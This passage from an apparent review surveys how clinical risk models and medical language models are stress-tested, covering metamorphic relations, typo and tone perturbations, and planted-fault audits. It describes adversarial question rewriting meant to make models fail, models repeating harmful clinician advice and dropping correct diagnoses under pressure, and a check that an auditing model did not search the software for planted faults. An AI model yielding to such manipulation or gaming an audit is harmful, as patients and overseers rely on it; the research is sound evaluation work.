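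Clinicians' actions can also enter a model through its inputs. A study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use, found that it did not seem to get more out of patient data than clinicians do. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024), the study's corresponding author, Jenna Wiens, says some of the model's input data probably encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already see symptoms. A tester could check for this by worsening a patient's vital signs while leaving the orders unchanged. If the predicted risk hardly changes until a blood culture order is added, the prediction depends mainly on doctors' decisions.

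One way to avoid the problem is to use an outcome other than death. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* describes models that predict which of ten treatments a deteriorating patient needs. Reviewers read the charts from 2,480 hospital stays and labeled the lifesaving treatments in each. A patient saved by prompt treatment is therefore labeled as having needed it, whereas in a mortality model the same patient counts as low-risk. The labels still depend on medical judgment, but they are closer to the decision staff have to make.

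### Testing the direction of change

Later work drops the requirement that a generated patient's risk must cross a threshold. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, borrow a method from software engineering for programs whose individual outputs nobody can verify. The tester compares two outputs. If *x′* is a sicker version of patient *x*, the model *f* must satisfy

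*f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*) − ε,

where ε is a tolerance of 0.01. They propose 12 such relations for intensive care, each with a source, most of them clinical guidelines. Predicted mortality should not fall when age rises by ten years or when lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, exceeds 4 mmol/L. One relation raises the heart rate and lowers the systolic pressure together, which is more realistic than changing either alone.

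This avoids having to label a patient as a death because of one abnormal sign. But a model that returns the same risk for everyone satisfies the inequality, so the test can detect predicted risk that falls when it should rise, but not predicted risk that stays the same. The channel-wise LSTM's flat response to glucose would pass, for example. To test responsiveness, the relation would have to require a minimum rise, and the tester would have to justify its size.

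Wu and colleagues also plan to have two or three intensive-care doctors review each relation and to check its direction against real patient data. The doctors' review should help, but the data check could do harm, because it would tend to remove the relations that matter most for treatment decisions, those where good care has reversed the pattern in the data. In the pneumonia records, for example, patients with asthma died less often, so the check would reject the relation "asthma must not lower the predicted risk".

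Their pilot used a small dataset on heart disease, with 61 test patients. When the researchers increased ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate poor blood supply, all three models predicted a lower risk for 77% to 87% of patients. The logistic regression had a negative weight for the feature. Yet the models still ranked patients well, which is surprising if they had learned the wrong direction of effect for such an important sign. A likely explanation is that the labels were reversed. Wu and colleagues report that 54.5% of patients have heart disease, but in the original data a little under 46% do. If so, the models were predicting the absence of heart disease, and many of the apparent violations were correct responses.

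*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight language models' predictions move in the expected direction when a patient's details are changed. The researchers made 166,731 altered versions of admission notes for 1,001 intensive-care patients, each with one change to a vital sign or demographic detail. When a vital sign was changed, the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction in 67.1% of cases on average if the models were given the full note, and in 87.9% if they were given a short template containing only vital signs and demographic details. Guessing would give about 50%. The researchers suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of any one sign.

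Checking which way the predicted risk moves can reveal a response that counting flipped decisions misses. With the templates, GPT-OSS-120B was correct for 93% of patients, the same accuracy as predicting that everyone survives, since 7% died. Its decision flipped in only 1.6% of the altered versions, but its predicted risk moved in the expected direction in 82.4%.

The test took the expected direction of change in risk from a severity scale with questionable steps. The scale classes a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg or more as "very high" and gives it the same severity as a pressure of 70 or less. Raising a patient's pressure from 115 to 145 therefore counts as making them much sicker, though for many intensive-care patients it does not. A model that slightly lowered its predicted risk would score worse, even though its answer may be right. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that high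 and low values can have different clinical effects. They also drew the altered values evenly from each range, and the range for very low oxygen saturation runs from 1% to 91%. About half of those values would be below 46%, so many of the supposedly sicker patients had readings that would first make a nurse suspect a loose sensor.

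## Changing the patient description given to a language model

A language model can estimate a patient's risk from a doctor's note, a patient's message or a table of results pasted in as text. Testers can change text in ways that have no equivalent in a row of numbers, such as adding a stray space, a worried tone or a colleague's opinion. Text also lacks the numerical distances used to limit changes to a table, so the limit has to depend on meaning, especially on which clinical facts stay the same.

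### Which answer ought to follow

| Change to the text | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts in another form | Typing errors, capital letters, a new layout | Stay the same |
| Different stated gender, where the condition affects both alike | "Female" becomes "male" | Stay the same |
| Extra fact with no bearing on the case | The patient's eye colour | Stay the same |
| Altered clinical value | Heart rate rises from 89 to 120 | Move in the expected direction |
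| Missing symptom | A clause about a rash disappears | Move if the symptom was informative |
| Impossible value or contradiction | A temperature of 48 °C | Name the problem |
| Someone's opinion | "I think this is pneumonia" | Move only as far as the opinion is good evidence |

The change of tone in the first row can also change the facts, because "I think I've developed a rash" is weaker evidence of a rash than "I've developed a rash".

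A prediction can change too much even when some change is justified. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, removed one clause at a time from a short description of psoriasis that he had written himself. The model, Clef-Flash, scores a fixed list of 24 diseases. Without the clause about silvery scales, the probability of psoriasis fell from above 99.99% to 0.12%, and that of impetigo, a skin infection, rose to 99.59%. Removing any other clause made almost no difference. Silvery scales are typical of psoriasis, so removing them should change the prediction, but the loss of one detail does not justify near-certainty about another disease.

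### The same question asked twice

The logistic model in the earlier examples gives the same risk every time it receives the same profile, but a language model may not. It builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from a list of likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 the answer should be repeatable, but often it isn't. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes a search for identifying details in hospital notes that gave varying results when repeated five times at temperature 0 with identical inputs. Claude Opus 4.8 did not accept a temperature setting through the service the researchers used. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites a partial explanation from Atil and colleagues: computers round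 decimal numbers, so a sum can come out slightly differently when a server handles more or fewer requests at once.

A language model's scores for the same patient can vary widely between runs. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports ten runs for each of 190 patients. The gap between a patient's highest and lowest score averaged 0.55, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 27 patients had consistent scores. Newer models also vary. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), researchers sent identical prompts repeatedly to 14 commercial deployments, including Claude Opus 5.5. None reproduced its output for every prompt, and twelve changed at least one assessment label. The prompts concerned medical device documents, so the rate could be different for patient records.

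This variation makes a flip harder to interpret. Suppose that a model recommends a doctor's visit in 90% of runs on the original message and 70% of runs on an altered one. One run of each will disagree 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). But two runs on the original message already disagree 18% of the time, so only 16 points of the disagreement come from the alteration. If *q* is the share of runs that recommend a visit before the change and *q′* the share afterwards, then

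extra disagreement = (*q′* − *q*)(1 − 2*q*).

When *q* is 50%, the extra disagreement is zero however large the alteration's effect. Subtracting the ordinary disagreement therefore hides real effects in the patients for whom the model's answers vary most between runs. Comparing the two shares directly avoids this but takes many runs. With five runs of each message, the difference between 90% and 70% has a standard error of about 24 points, which is larger than the difference itself. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is about 5 points.

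*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends running each case repeatedly, with fixed settings and a locked version of the model. The tester should also access the model the same way the hospital does. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.3's answers to health questions were over 100 words longer through two of three access methods than through the third.

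### Typing errors, tone and gender

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tests whether changes without clinical content alter the treatment a model recommends. It uses two sets of patient questions. The first, OncQA, pairs GPT-4-written summaries of cancer patients with messages from those patients, and the second contains health questions posted on Reddit. The researchers removed cases in which gender matters medically, which left 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts.

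They altered each text in nine ways. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the message sound unsure ("maybe", "I think") or made it "colourful" with exclamations and words such as "really". Simple programs replaced full stops with exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or lower case, introduced typing errors at 3% of characters, or inserted extra spaces and line breaks at 1.5% of positions.

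Four models from 2023 and 2024 answered the messages: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a 20-billion-parameter medical model. Llama-3-8B then extracted three decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such as a test. The researchers ran each text three times at temperature 0.7 and subtracted the disagreement between repeated runs on the original text. The table gives the remaining rate of changed decisions, in percentage points, averaged over the models and both datasets. The last column counts only changes from recommending a visit to not recommending one.

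| Change | Manage at home | Visit | Resource | Visit withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Unsure | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
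| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The 0.9-point effect of extra spaces on visits combines changes in both directions. If both rates count all cases, withdrawn visits rose by 4.0 points and newly recommended visits fell by about 3, so the share of answers recommending a visit dropped by about 7 points. By contrast, colourful language produced the most flips for managing at home, but they were almost evenly divided between more care and less. Gourabathina and colleagues present their results as general brittleness and do not claim that any change has a reliable direction, although several appear to have one in their figures for visits.

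When the researchers could compare the models' answers with clinicians' answers, they found that the altered texts led the models to wrongly recommend home management about 4 percentage points more often. For most of the nine changes, the models withdrew the recommendation to visit a clinician more often for women than for men, and did so wrongly more often. When the change was adding extra spaces, the gap in errors between women and men averaged about 7%.

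The researchers also removed the gender from each text and had each model guess it. They found similar gaps when they grouped patients by these guesses. Because the guesses were little better than chance, the groups did not match the patients' actual genders, but the groups may have differed in how ill the patients were. In the cancer data, GPT-4 never suggested urgent action for a patient it had guessed to be female.

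Several details weaken the study. In the printed example of extra spaces, the word "male" also appears twice in a woman's message, and in the example of removed gender, the record still has a line reading "Gender: male". These may be printing errors, but if the data contain them, the tests did not isolate the effects of adding spaces or removing gender. The check at temperature 0 is also hard to interpret. The study's text reports an average flip rate of 24%, on the assumption that identical inputs never disagree, but the accompanying table lists 24% for the unaltered text. If the table is right, typing errors and capitals added less than one percentage point to the flip rate.

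A second experiment used 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases and measured whether the model named the right disease. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the model read the whole case at once and 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient. These figures are practically the same, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse. It is also odd that capitals in the case description reduced accuracy as much in conversation as when the model read the case directly, because in conversation a second language model reads the description and writes the patient's replies in its own words.

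### Irrelevant facts and different layouts

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) generated 50 artificial patients with 15 features each, such as diagnosis, sleep and a depression score, and asked four models for a numerical score of each patient's risk of hospitalisation. They then added facts with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour, recycling habits and whether the patient likes chocolate, five at a time, up to 50. With four versions of the instructions and five repeats, this came to 44,000 runs.

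For each patient, Panda and colleagues calculated instability, the absolute difference between the average score with the extra facts and the average score without them. GPT-4o mini's instability grew as facts accumulated under all four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's clearly grew under the neutral instructions, and Llama 3.3 70B's grew under three of the four. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly showed no reliable trend. Some results that they count as significant do not meet the stricter threshold they set to allow for multiple tests. For example, the *p*-value for Claude under the "clinical judgment" instructions is 0.012, above the threshold of about 0.004.

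An absolute difference is never negative, so random variation alone produces some instability. With five runs in each average, this instability is about half the standard deviation between runs. If scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 4 points, a model that ignores eye colour will still show an instability of about 2. Constant random variation would not create an upward trend, but Panda and colleagues also found that the scores became more variable as they added facts. Part of the increase in instability may therefore come from greater random variation, without any shift in the average risk. Either would affect a doctor who asks the model once, but averaging several runs reduces only the random variation.

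The wording of the instructions may also have encouraged the models to use the extra facts. Two of the four versions required the contributions of the patient's features to sum exactly to the total risk score. A model that has to divide up a score this way may well assign some of it to an extra fact, such as the patient's pet.

The layout of a patient's record can also affect a language model's performance, even when the facts stay the same. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compares 15 language models on seven outcomes using hospital records from the Boston databases. Writing the records in JSON, a format that pairs each name with its value, consistently improved the open-source models, while large proprietary models did better with a different layout. The language models had not yet outperformed traditional models at predicting outcomes, so a hospital that switched to one would add a new source of flipped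 predictions without gaining accuracy.

### Contradictory and impossible values

Many altered records in the mortality test by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues describe impossible patients, because the researchers made only one change to each record. For a patient with a blood pressure of 118/75, every systolic value in their "very low" class (1 to 70 mmHg) is below the diastolic pressure, and about four in ten values in the "very high" diastolic class (90 to 140) are above the systolic. The scoring counts a higher predicted risk of death as correct in all these cases. A warning about the contradiction would not improve a model's score, because the researchers took only probabilities from the models. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. This could show that an odd reading affects the model even when the risk estimate hardly changes.

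*Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025) randomly corrupted 5% to 20% of the structured values before a language model processed them. The system outperformed its competitors at every level of corruption, but average performance doesn't show how many patients' predictions flipped or whether the system would have flagged an impossible value.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested whether models point out an impossible value. They took medical exam questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced one number with an impossible one. They added the option "There is false/impossible information in the text", told the model to choose it if it applied, and counted keeping the original answer as a failure.

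One example given to Claude Sonnet 4 raises a patient's creatinine from 4.2 to 420 mg/dL. No patient could have that level, but 420 µmol/L is about 4.8 mg/dL, close to the original. A doctor would probably suspect a unit error and make the same diagnosis. The most useful reply would report the problem and give the diagnosis that follows if the unit is wrong, but the exam format allows only one of the two. The instructions also explicitly warn the model that a number may be false, which makes the test easier than real use, where the model gets no such warning.

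Patient data can also be wrong even when every value is believable. *Same Patient, Different Order* cites a 2026 study by Klang and colleagues in which clinical agents (language models that can carry out tasks in a record system) acted without noticing that the patient's identity was wrong.

### From data-entry errors to logic puzzles

Pan and colleagues used six kinds of change, including the impossible number, and ranked them by how likely something similar is to happen in practice.

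| Change | Plausibility | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | High | The option saying that the text contains false information |
| Misleading opinion ("most of your colleagues think…") | High | Unchanged |
| Irrelevant story | Medium | Unchanged |
| Extra answer options | Low | Unchanged |
| Correct option replaced by "none of the options are correct" | Low | The replacement |
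| Question inverted ("which is *not*…") | Low | All the other options |

They tested 16 models, with versions dated from August 2024 (GPT-4o) to June 2025 (a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each model, they took 100 questions it had answered correctly. Another model, o3, then chose changes or combinations of them for up to five rounds, stopping at the first wrong answer. On average, the models eventually answered 94% of these questions wrong. The most resistant model, o4-mini, answered 69% wrong.

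The 94% is not an estimate of how often models fail in a clinic. Inverting the question caused the most failures, 60% on average, and Pan and colleagues rank it among the least plausible changes. They also marked incomplete lists of options as wrong. DeepSeek-R1, for example, failed a question about what was not the cause of a patient's flank pain because it named only three of the correct options. The irrelevant stories could also echo an answer option. In a question with IL-13 among its options, the added sentence says that a cousin's favourite number is 13.

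Allowing five attempts raises the rate further. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of making the model fail, 94% of answers would fail within five. Some would fail even if nothing were changed, because a model that answers a question correctly in 80% of runs has a 67% chance of getting it wrong at least once in five. Pan and colleagues limited this by using temperature 0 where they could, but o3, which was also one of the tested models, has no temperature setting. They repeated the whole test three times for three models, and o3's failure rate varied by only 2.5 points around 77.3%. The overall rate is therefore reproducible, but these repeats do not separate failures caused by the changes from those that would have occurred if the same unchanged question had been asked five times.

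Their second test, which is closer to practice, used 192 open-ended health questions, only the three changes of high or medium plausibility, and one attempt per case. Doctors had written criteria for a good answer, such as sending the patient to an emergency department. The attacking model picked a criterion that the original answer met and rewrote the question to make the new answer violate it. This succeeded in 76% of cases on average for the six best models, and two doctors judged at least 92% of a sample of the rewritten questions valid. Because the attacking model targeted a known criterion, the 76% figure, like the attack success rates for tables, measures how easily a damaging change can be found, not how often one would occur by accident.

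### A clinician's mistaken suggestion

Doctors often include their own opinion when they question a language model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how this changes the model's answer, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in 21 configurations, most of which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model first proposed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. The list was either an expert's, which included the correct diagnosis, or a mistaken one, which omitted it and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take. The study ran every case 20 times under each condition to distinguish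 the effect of the list from ordinary variation between answers.

When given the mistaken list, the models included the correct diagnosis in their answers 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 with more reasoning, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Because the results varied this much between settings of a single model, they cannot replace tests of models released since. The expert's list raised the rate by 20.4 points, but it contained the answer, so part of that gain could have come from copying alone.

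The models also repeated harmful advice. Clinicians had graded each mistaken step by the harm it could cause. On average, models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of the 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half of them. The first figure reflects what a model might occasionally recommend, and the second what it would typically recommend. Neither measures how much the clinician's advice influenced the models. Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps, but its answers overlapped with the harmful suggestions barely more than when it had not seen them, so it would probably have proposed most of those steps anyway.

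Lopez and colleagues then argued against the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o corrected its diagnosis every time it had been wrong, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one in 97% of cases. More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its diagnosis. The share of correct diagnoses that it kept after a wrong argument rose from 54.3% to 93.8%, but the share of wrong diagnoses that it corrected after a sound argument fell from 86.4% to 26.3%. Tramèr and colleagues found the same trade-off between sensitivity and invariance with handwritten digits. A test that used only wrong arguments would have shown GPT-5's improvement and missed its decline.

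Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis often made it more persuasive, but had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which abandoned a correct diagnosis in 42.9% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and in 73.9% when the clinician gave none.

A statement of doubt, however, had a sensible effect. When the researchers put words such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's mistaken list, GPT-5 without reasoning no longer lost accuracy, and it still benefited from the expert's list. Hedging in a colleague's opinion is a reason to give that opinion less weight, whereas hedging in a patient's message should not change the recommendation if the symptoms are the same. A tester therefore has to know who is expressing doubt before deciding whether a changed answer is an error.

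## Scoring a test and checking that it finds known faults

The tests described so far report flip rates, areas under curves, average changes and shares of alarms. These figures are hard to compare, and some change greatly when the tester counts different patients or scales the data differently. A good score also means little if the test would have missed a fault. Testers can check this by deliberately putting a fault into a model and seeing whether the test finds it.

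### What four common measures leave out

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of tested patients for whom the search finds an allowed change that flips the prediction | How large the change was, which way the decision went, and how likely the change is to happen by accident |
| Flips in each direction | Alarms lost and alarms gained, counted separately | How far the probability moved |
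| Median smallest change | The change that flips the middle patient, in clinical units such as mmHg | The patients who flip most easily |
| Discrimination after perturbation | How well the model still ranks patients by risk | Whether anyone crossed the threshold |

The attack success rate depends on which patients are counted. In the intensive-care test by Simonetto and colleagues, the attack on TabNet succeeded for 93% of the deaths that the model had predicted. The rate is 74% among all deaths and about 6% among all patients, because few patients died and the attack was not applied to survivors. Each figure is correct, but someone who read only the last one might think the model safe. Including patients whom the model had already misclassified causes a different problem, because flipping a wrong prediction corrects it.

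Counting the two directions separately matters because flips in one direction do more harm than flips in the other. Suppose that two attacks each flip the predictions for 90 of 1,000 patients. The first causes 80 false alarms and 10 missed deaths, and the second causes 30 false alarms and 60 missed deaths. The invented mortality model's threshold of 20% implies that a missed death is four times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the first attack does 120 units and the second 270, although both have a flip rate of 9%.

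The median smallest change is easier for a clinician to judge than a success rate, but it can be falsely reassuring. If only blood pressure is allowed to change, the median for the five invented patients in the first section is 14 mmHg, which sounds safe, yet the predictions for two of them flip after a rise of 5 mmHg or less. Reporting the share of patients whose predictions flip after a change below a clinically meaningful size also helps. The median can also be too high if the search misses smaller changes that would have worked, or too low if the tester drops the patients for whom the search found nothing.

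Discrimination is usually reported as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold. If every pressure sensor on a ward reads 7 mmHg too high, the invented model adds 0.175 to everyone's log-odds. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but every patient whose predicted risk was between about 17% and 20% now triggers an alarm.

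### Scaling, distance and random changes

A budget of 0.1 is meaningless without a unit. For systolic pressure in the invented model, 0.1 could be a tenth of a standard deviation (2 mmHg), a tenth of a range from 60 to 180 (12 mmHg) or a tenth of 1 mmHg. These changes move the log-odds by 0.05, 0.30 and 0.0025 respectively. The patient at 18% needs a move of 0.13 to be classified differently, so changing pressure alone flips this patient's classification only under the second scaling.

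Testers can account for the number of patients near the threshold by reporting the flip rate separately for each band of predicted risk, or by running the same search on a logistic regression trained on the same data. If the complex model's predictions flip more often than the logistic regression's among patients equally far from the threshold, the position of the threshold cannot explain the difference.

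Random changes of the same size are the other useful comparison. In the table below, repeat blood pressure readings vary around the recorded one with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg (an invented figure), and a search may change the recorded pressure by up to twice that.

| Predicted risk | Chance that a repeat reading flips the decision | Does a search within 10 mmHg flip it? |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 31% | Yes |
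| 18% | 15% | Yes |
| 17% | 6% | Yes |
| 16% | 1.5% | No |
| 15% | 0.3% | No |

On a ward with equal numbers of patients at these five levels, the search would find a flip rate of 60%, while repeating every measurement would flip about 11% of predictions. The gap grows with the number of inputs, as in the earlier example with 3,648.

The AUC can show the same gap. Suppose the invented model's log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among both survivors and patients who die, and the two averages are 1.2 apart. The AUC is then 0.80. A search that moves each of three features by 0.11 standard deviations raises the log-odds by 0.13 for every survivor and lowers them by 0.13 for every patient who dies, which reduces the AUC to 0.75. If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.11 standard deviations at random, the AUC stays at 0.80.

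### Measuring ordinary noise

Laboratories have measured how much results vary, so testers need not guess. Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is Varied*, used such measurements to test models that diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood tests. They distinguish biological variation, the movement of a person's values around their usual level, from analytical variation, the scatter that the instrument adds. If CV_I and CV_A are the sizes of the two as fractions of the result *x*, the standard deviation of the combined noise is

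*x* · √(CV_A² + CV_I²).

For a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL with 5% biological and 3% analytical variation (invented figures), the combined standard deviation is 0.058 mg/dL. The difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, because both results vary. Two results can therefore differ by up to about 0.16 mg/dL, or about two standard deviations of the difference, without suggesting any change in the patient.

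Campagner and colleagues used records of 1,422 patients tested for COVID-19 in the emergency department of a Milan hospital. They trained seven common types of model and added random noise to the records used to test them. The noise reduced the best AUC from 0.87 to 0.69 and the best accuracy from 80% to 50%.

That is a lot of damage for changes no larger than the normal variation in a blood test. Campagner and colleagues report, as evidence that the noise was realistic, that the distributions of four important features hardly changed. This check cannot show that the individual changes were small, because swapping results between patients would also leave the distributions unchanged.

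The printed formula for the noise also puts the standard deviation into a covariance matrix, which should contain its square. This may be only a notation error, but if the program did the same, features with small values received far too much noise. For example, a result of 0.03 with 15% variation would get noise with a standard deviation of 0.067 instead of 0.0045.

The noise was also independent for each feature, which Campagner and colleagues call a strong but widely used assumption. Neutrophils are a type of white blood cell, so adding separate noise to the neutrophil count and the total white cell count can produce more neutrophils than white cells. Measuring real patients twice avoids such problems. Campagner and colleagues cite a 1997 report in which computer readings of heart traces recorded one minute apart differed grossly in 4 of 10 cases.

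Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, suggest using Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how laboratory uncertainty affects a model's predictions. The tester generates perhaps 1,000 noisy versions of one patient's record, runs the model on each, and counts how many predictions fall on the other side of the threshold from the original prediction. They also warn that a model trained on results from one laboratory method may do worse on results from another, even if the test has the same name and unit.

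Differences of this kind do not average out as random noise does. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* describes a way to estimate their effect before a hospital adopts a model. Analysts specify how measurements at the new site are likely to differ, apply that difference to the validation data, and recalculate the model's performance. The paper's simulations covered a single feature that varied more at the new site, and even this could substantially affect performance.

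For yes-or-no fields, noise means that some entries are wrong. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* reports a simulation that reversed entries in US health records, both at random and in patterned ways. Accuracy and AUC fell as the share of wrong entries grew, and errors in minor variables also reduced performance. Small error rates add up across a record. If each of 14 yes-or-no fields has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a quarter of patients have at least one wrong entry.

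### A searched-for change presented as laboratory noise

In *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 1,006 adults who had been in hospital with COVID-19 in Moscow would still have symptoms about six months after discharge. They altered the data with two adversarial attacks, the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1 and projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.3. They describe such changes as mimicking plausible laboratory measurement noise.

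The models used age, smoking and existing illnesses such as asthma and diabetes, but no laboratory results. Age was the only continuous input, and a tenth of its standard deviation is probably about a year and a half. The other inputs were yes or no, so a real error in one would be a yes recorded as a no, or the reverse, rather than a change of 0.1.

The attacks also used each patient's outcome to choose changes that would make the prediction worse, whereas noise does not depend on the outcome. With 15 inputs, the chance that independent errors all point in the harmful direction is 1 in 32,768. If the inputs have equal weights in a linear model, the change found by an attack has about four times the typical effect of a random change of the same size.

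The stronger attack also did less damage than the weaker one. The graph neural network's AUC fell on average from 0.589 to 0.503 under the one-step attack with a budget of 0.1, but only to 0.536 under the stronger attack with a budget of 0.3. Every change within 0.1 is also within 0.3, so a search that works should do at least as much damage with the larger budget. Part of the explanation is that the stronger attack took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move no input by more than 0.2. Even that should have been enough to match the weaker attack, so the search probably failed to find the most harmful changes.

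The network was not very accurate even before the attacks. Its AUC varied by about 0.06 between parts of the data, and the first attack lowered it by 0.086. Krivonosov and colleagues say that all their models were sensitive to perturbations, but they print robustness results for only one type of network. They report no results for random changes of equal size, which would have directly measured the effect of noise.

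A search can still help to show whether noise would flip a prediction if it is limited to changes the size of real errors. When a thorough search finds no flip within the range of normal variation, noise in that range is unlikely to cause one.

### Writing down what a test must cover

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 large medical models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets, which shows little unless one knows how the datasets differ. Tests on data from outside hospitals were the evidence for 9.8%, and tests on deliberately shifted data for 5.9%.

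One proposal is to write a specification for each clinical task, listing the conditions under which the model has to keep working. The specification should name what degrades the input and which performance measure must be protected. For a health-record model, the tests would cover misspellings and substituted medical terms rather than every string within a certain number of edits.

One example is a chatbot that handles requests for non-prescription medicines. Its test specification lists typos, missing patient information, drug interactions, requests for prescription drugs and requests for drugs that do not exist. The right response to some of these is to refuse. The specification sets no pass marks and rarely gives the size of a change. "Typos" could mean one wrong letter or twenty, so two testers could both follow the specification and get different results.

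Laboratory medicine offers a way to set the sizes. According to Smith, Messenger and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the laboratory*, international guidelines favour limits on measurement error that come from its expected effect on patients' outcomes. A hospital could do the same for a risk model by asking how many wrongly changed treatment decisions it would accept, and working back to the largest error that keeps the number below that. An invented specification for a mortality model might include these entries:

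| Change | Where the size comes from | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat blood pressure reading | Two readings on the same patients in this hospital | Fewer than 2% of decisions flip |
| Creatinine from another laboratory | The same samples measured in both laboratories | No more than 1 extra missed death per 1,000 patients |
| Latest creatinine missing | How often results arrive late | Probability moves by less than 3 points |
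| Creatinine in the wrong unit | Multiply by 88 | The system names the value and gives no prediction |
| Falling pressure with rising heart rate | Records of patients who deteriorated | Risk rises by an amount agreed with clinicians |

Li and Plebani recommend keeping a file for each laboratory model that lists every test with its unit, method, instrument, calibration status and any known imprecision. Most of the sizes in the second column could come from such a file. Writing the specification before testing also prevents testers from choosing the budget that gives the result they want.

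A specification covers only the faults that somebody expected. A search within a set distance of a patient's data can find others, such as a sharp jump in predicted risk at an odd blood pressure. Xian and colleagues regard the two kinds of test as compatible, and a hospital has good reason to run both.

### Planting faults in stroke models

When a test finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the test may be weak. Testers can distinguish these explanations by planting a fault and checking whether the test finds it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted faults to measure how well OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could audit risk models that it could only query.

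Their data came from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients in 36 countries. They trained four types of model on the patients who entered the trial earlier: logistic regression, boosted trees, a neural network, and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few pairs of features. Each type predicted two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models, by adding a planted change δ to the log-odds:

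*f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + δ(*x*).

| Planted fault | What δ does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Subtracts 1.0 for patients who share two or three characteristics | Women with a visual field defect |
| Reversed direction | Turns a known risk factor's effect into its opposite | Drowsiness lowers the risk |
| Implausible step | Adds or subtracts 1.0 above a cut point | Subtracts 1.0 when systolic pressure exceeds 179 mmHg |

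In the last example, suppose a patient with a pressure of 179 has a predicted risk of 30%. The log-odds are ln(0.30/0.70), or −0.85. When the reading rises to 180, the log-odds drop to −1.85 and the risk falls to about 14%. If the alarm threshold is 20%, a rise of 1 mmHg cancels the alarm. The step affected 28% of the training patients. A search that follows the model's slope could easily miss this jump, just as it can miss jumps in tree models.

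GPT-6 Astra sent invented patients to each model and received log-odds. It did not see the models' parameters or the trial data, and did not know which models had a planted fault. It audited each of the 32 models three separate times. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first audit, used a program to apply them, and read the tool calls afterwards to check that GPT-6 Astra had not searched the software for the faults.

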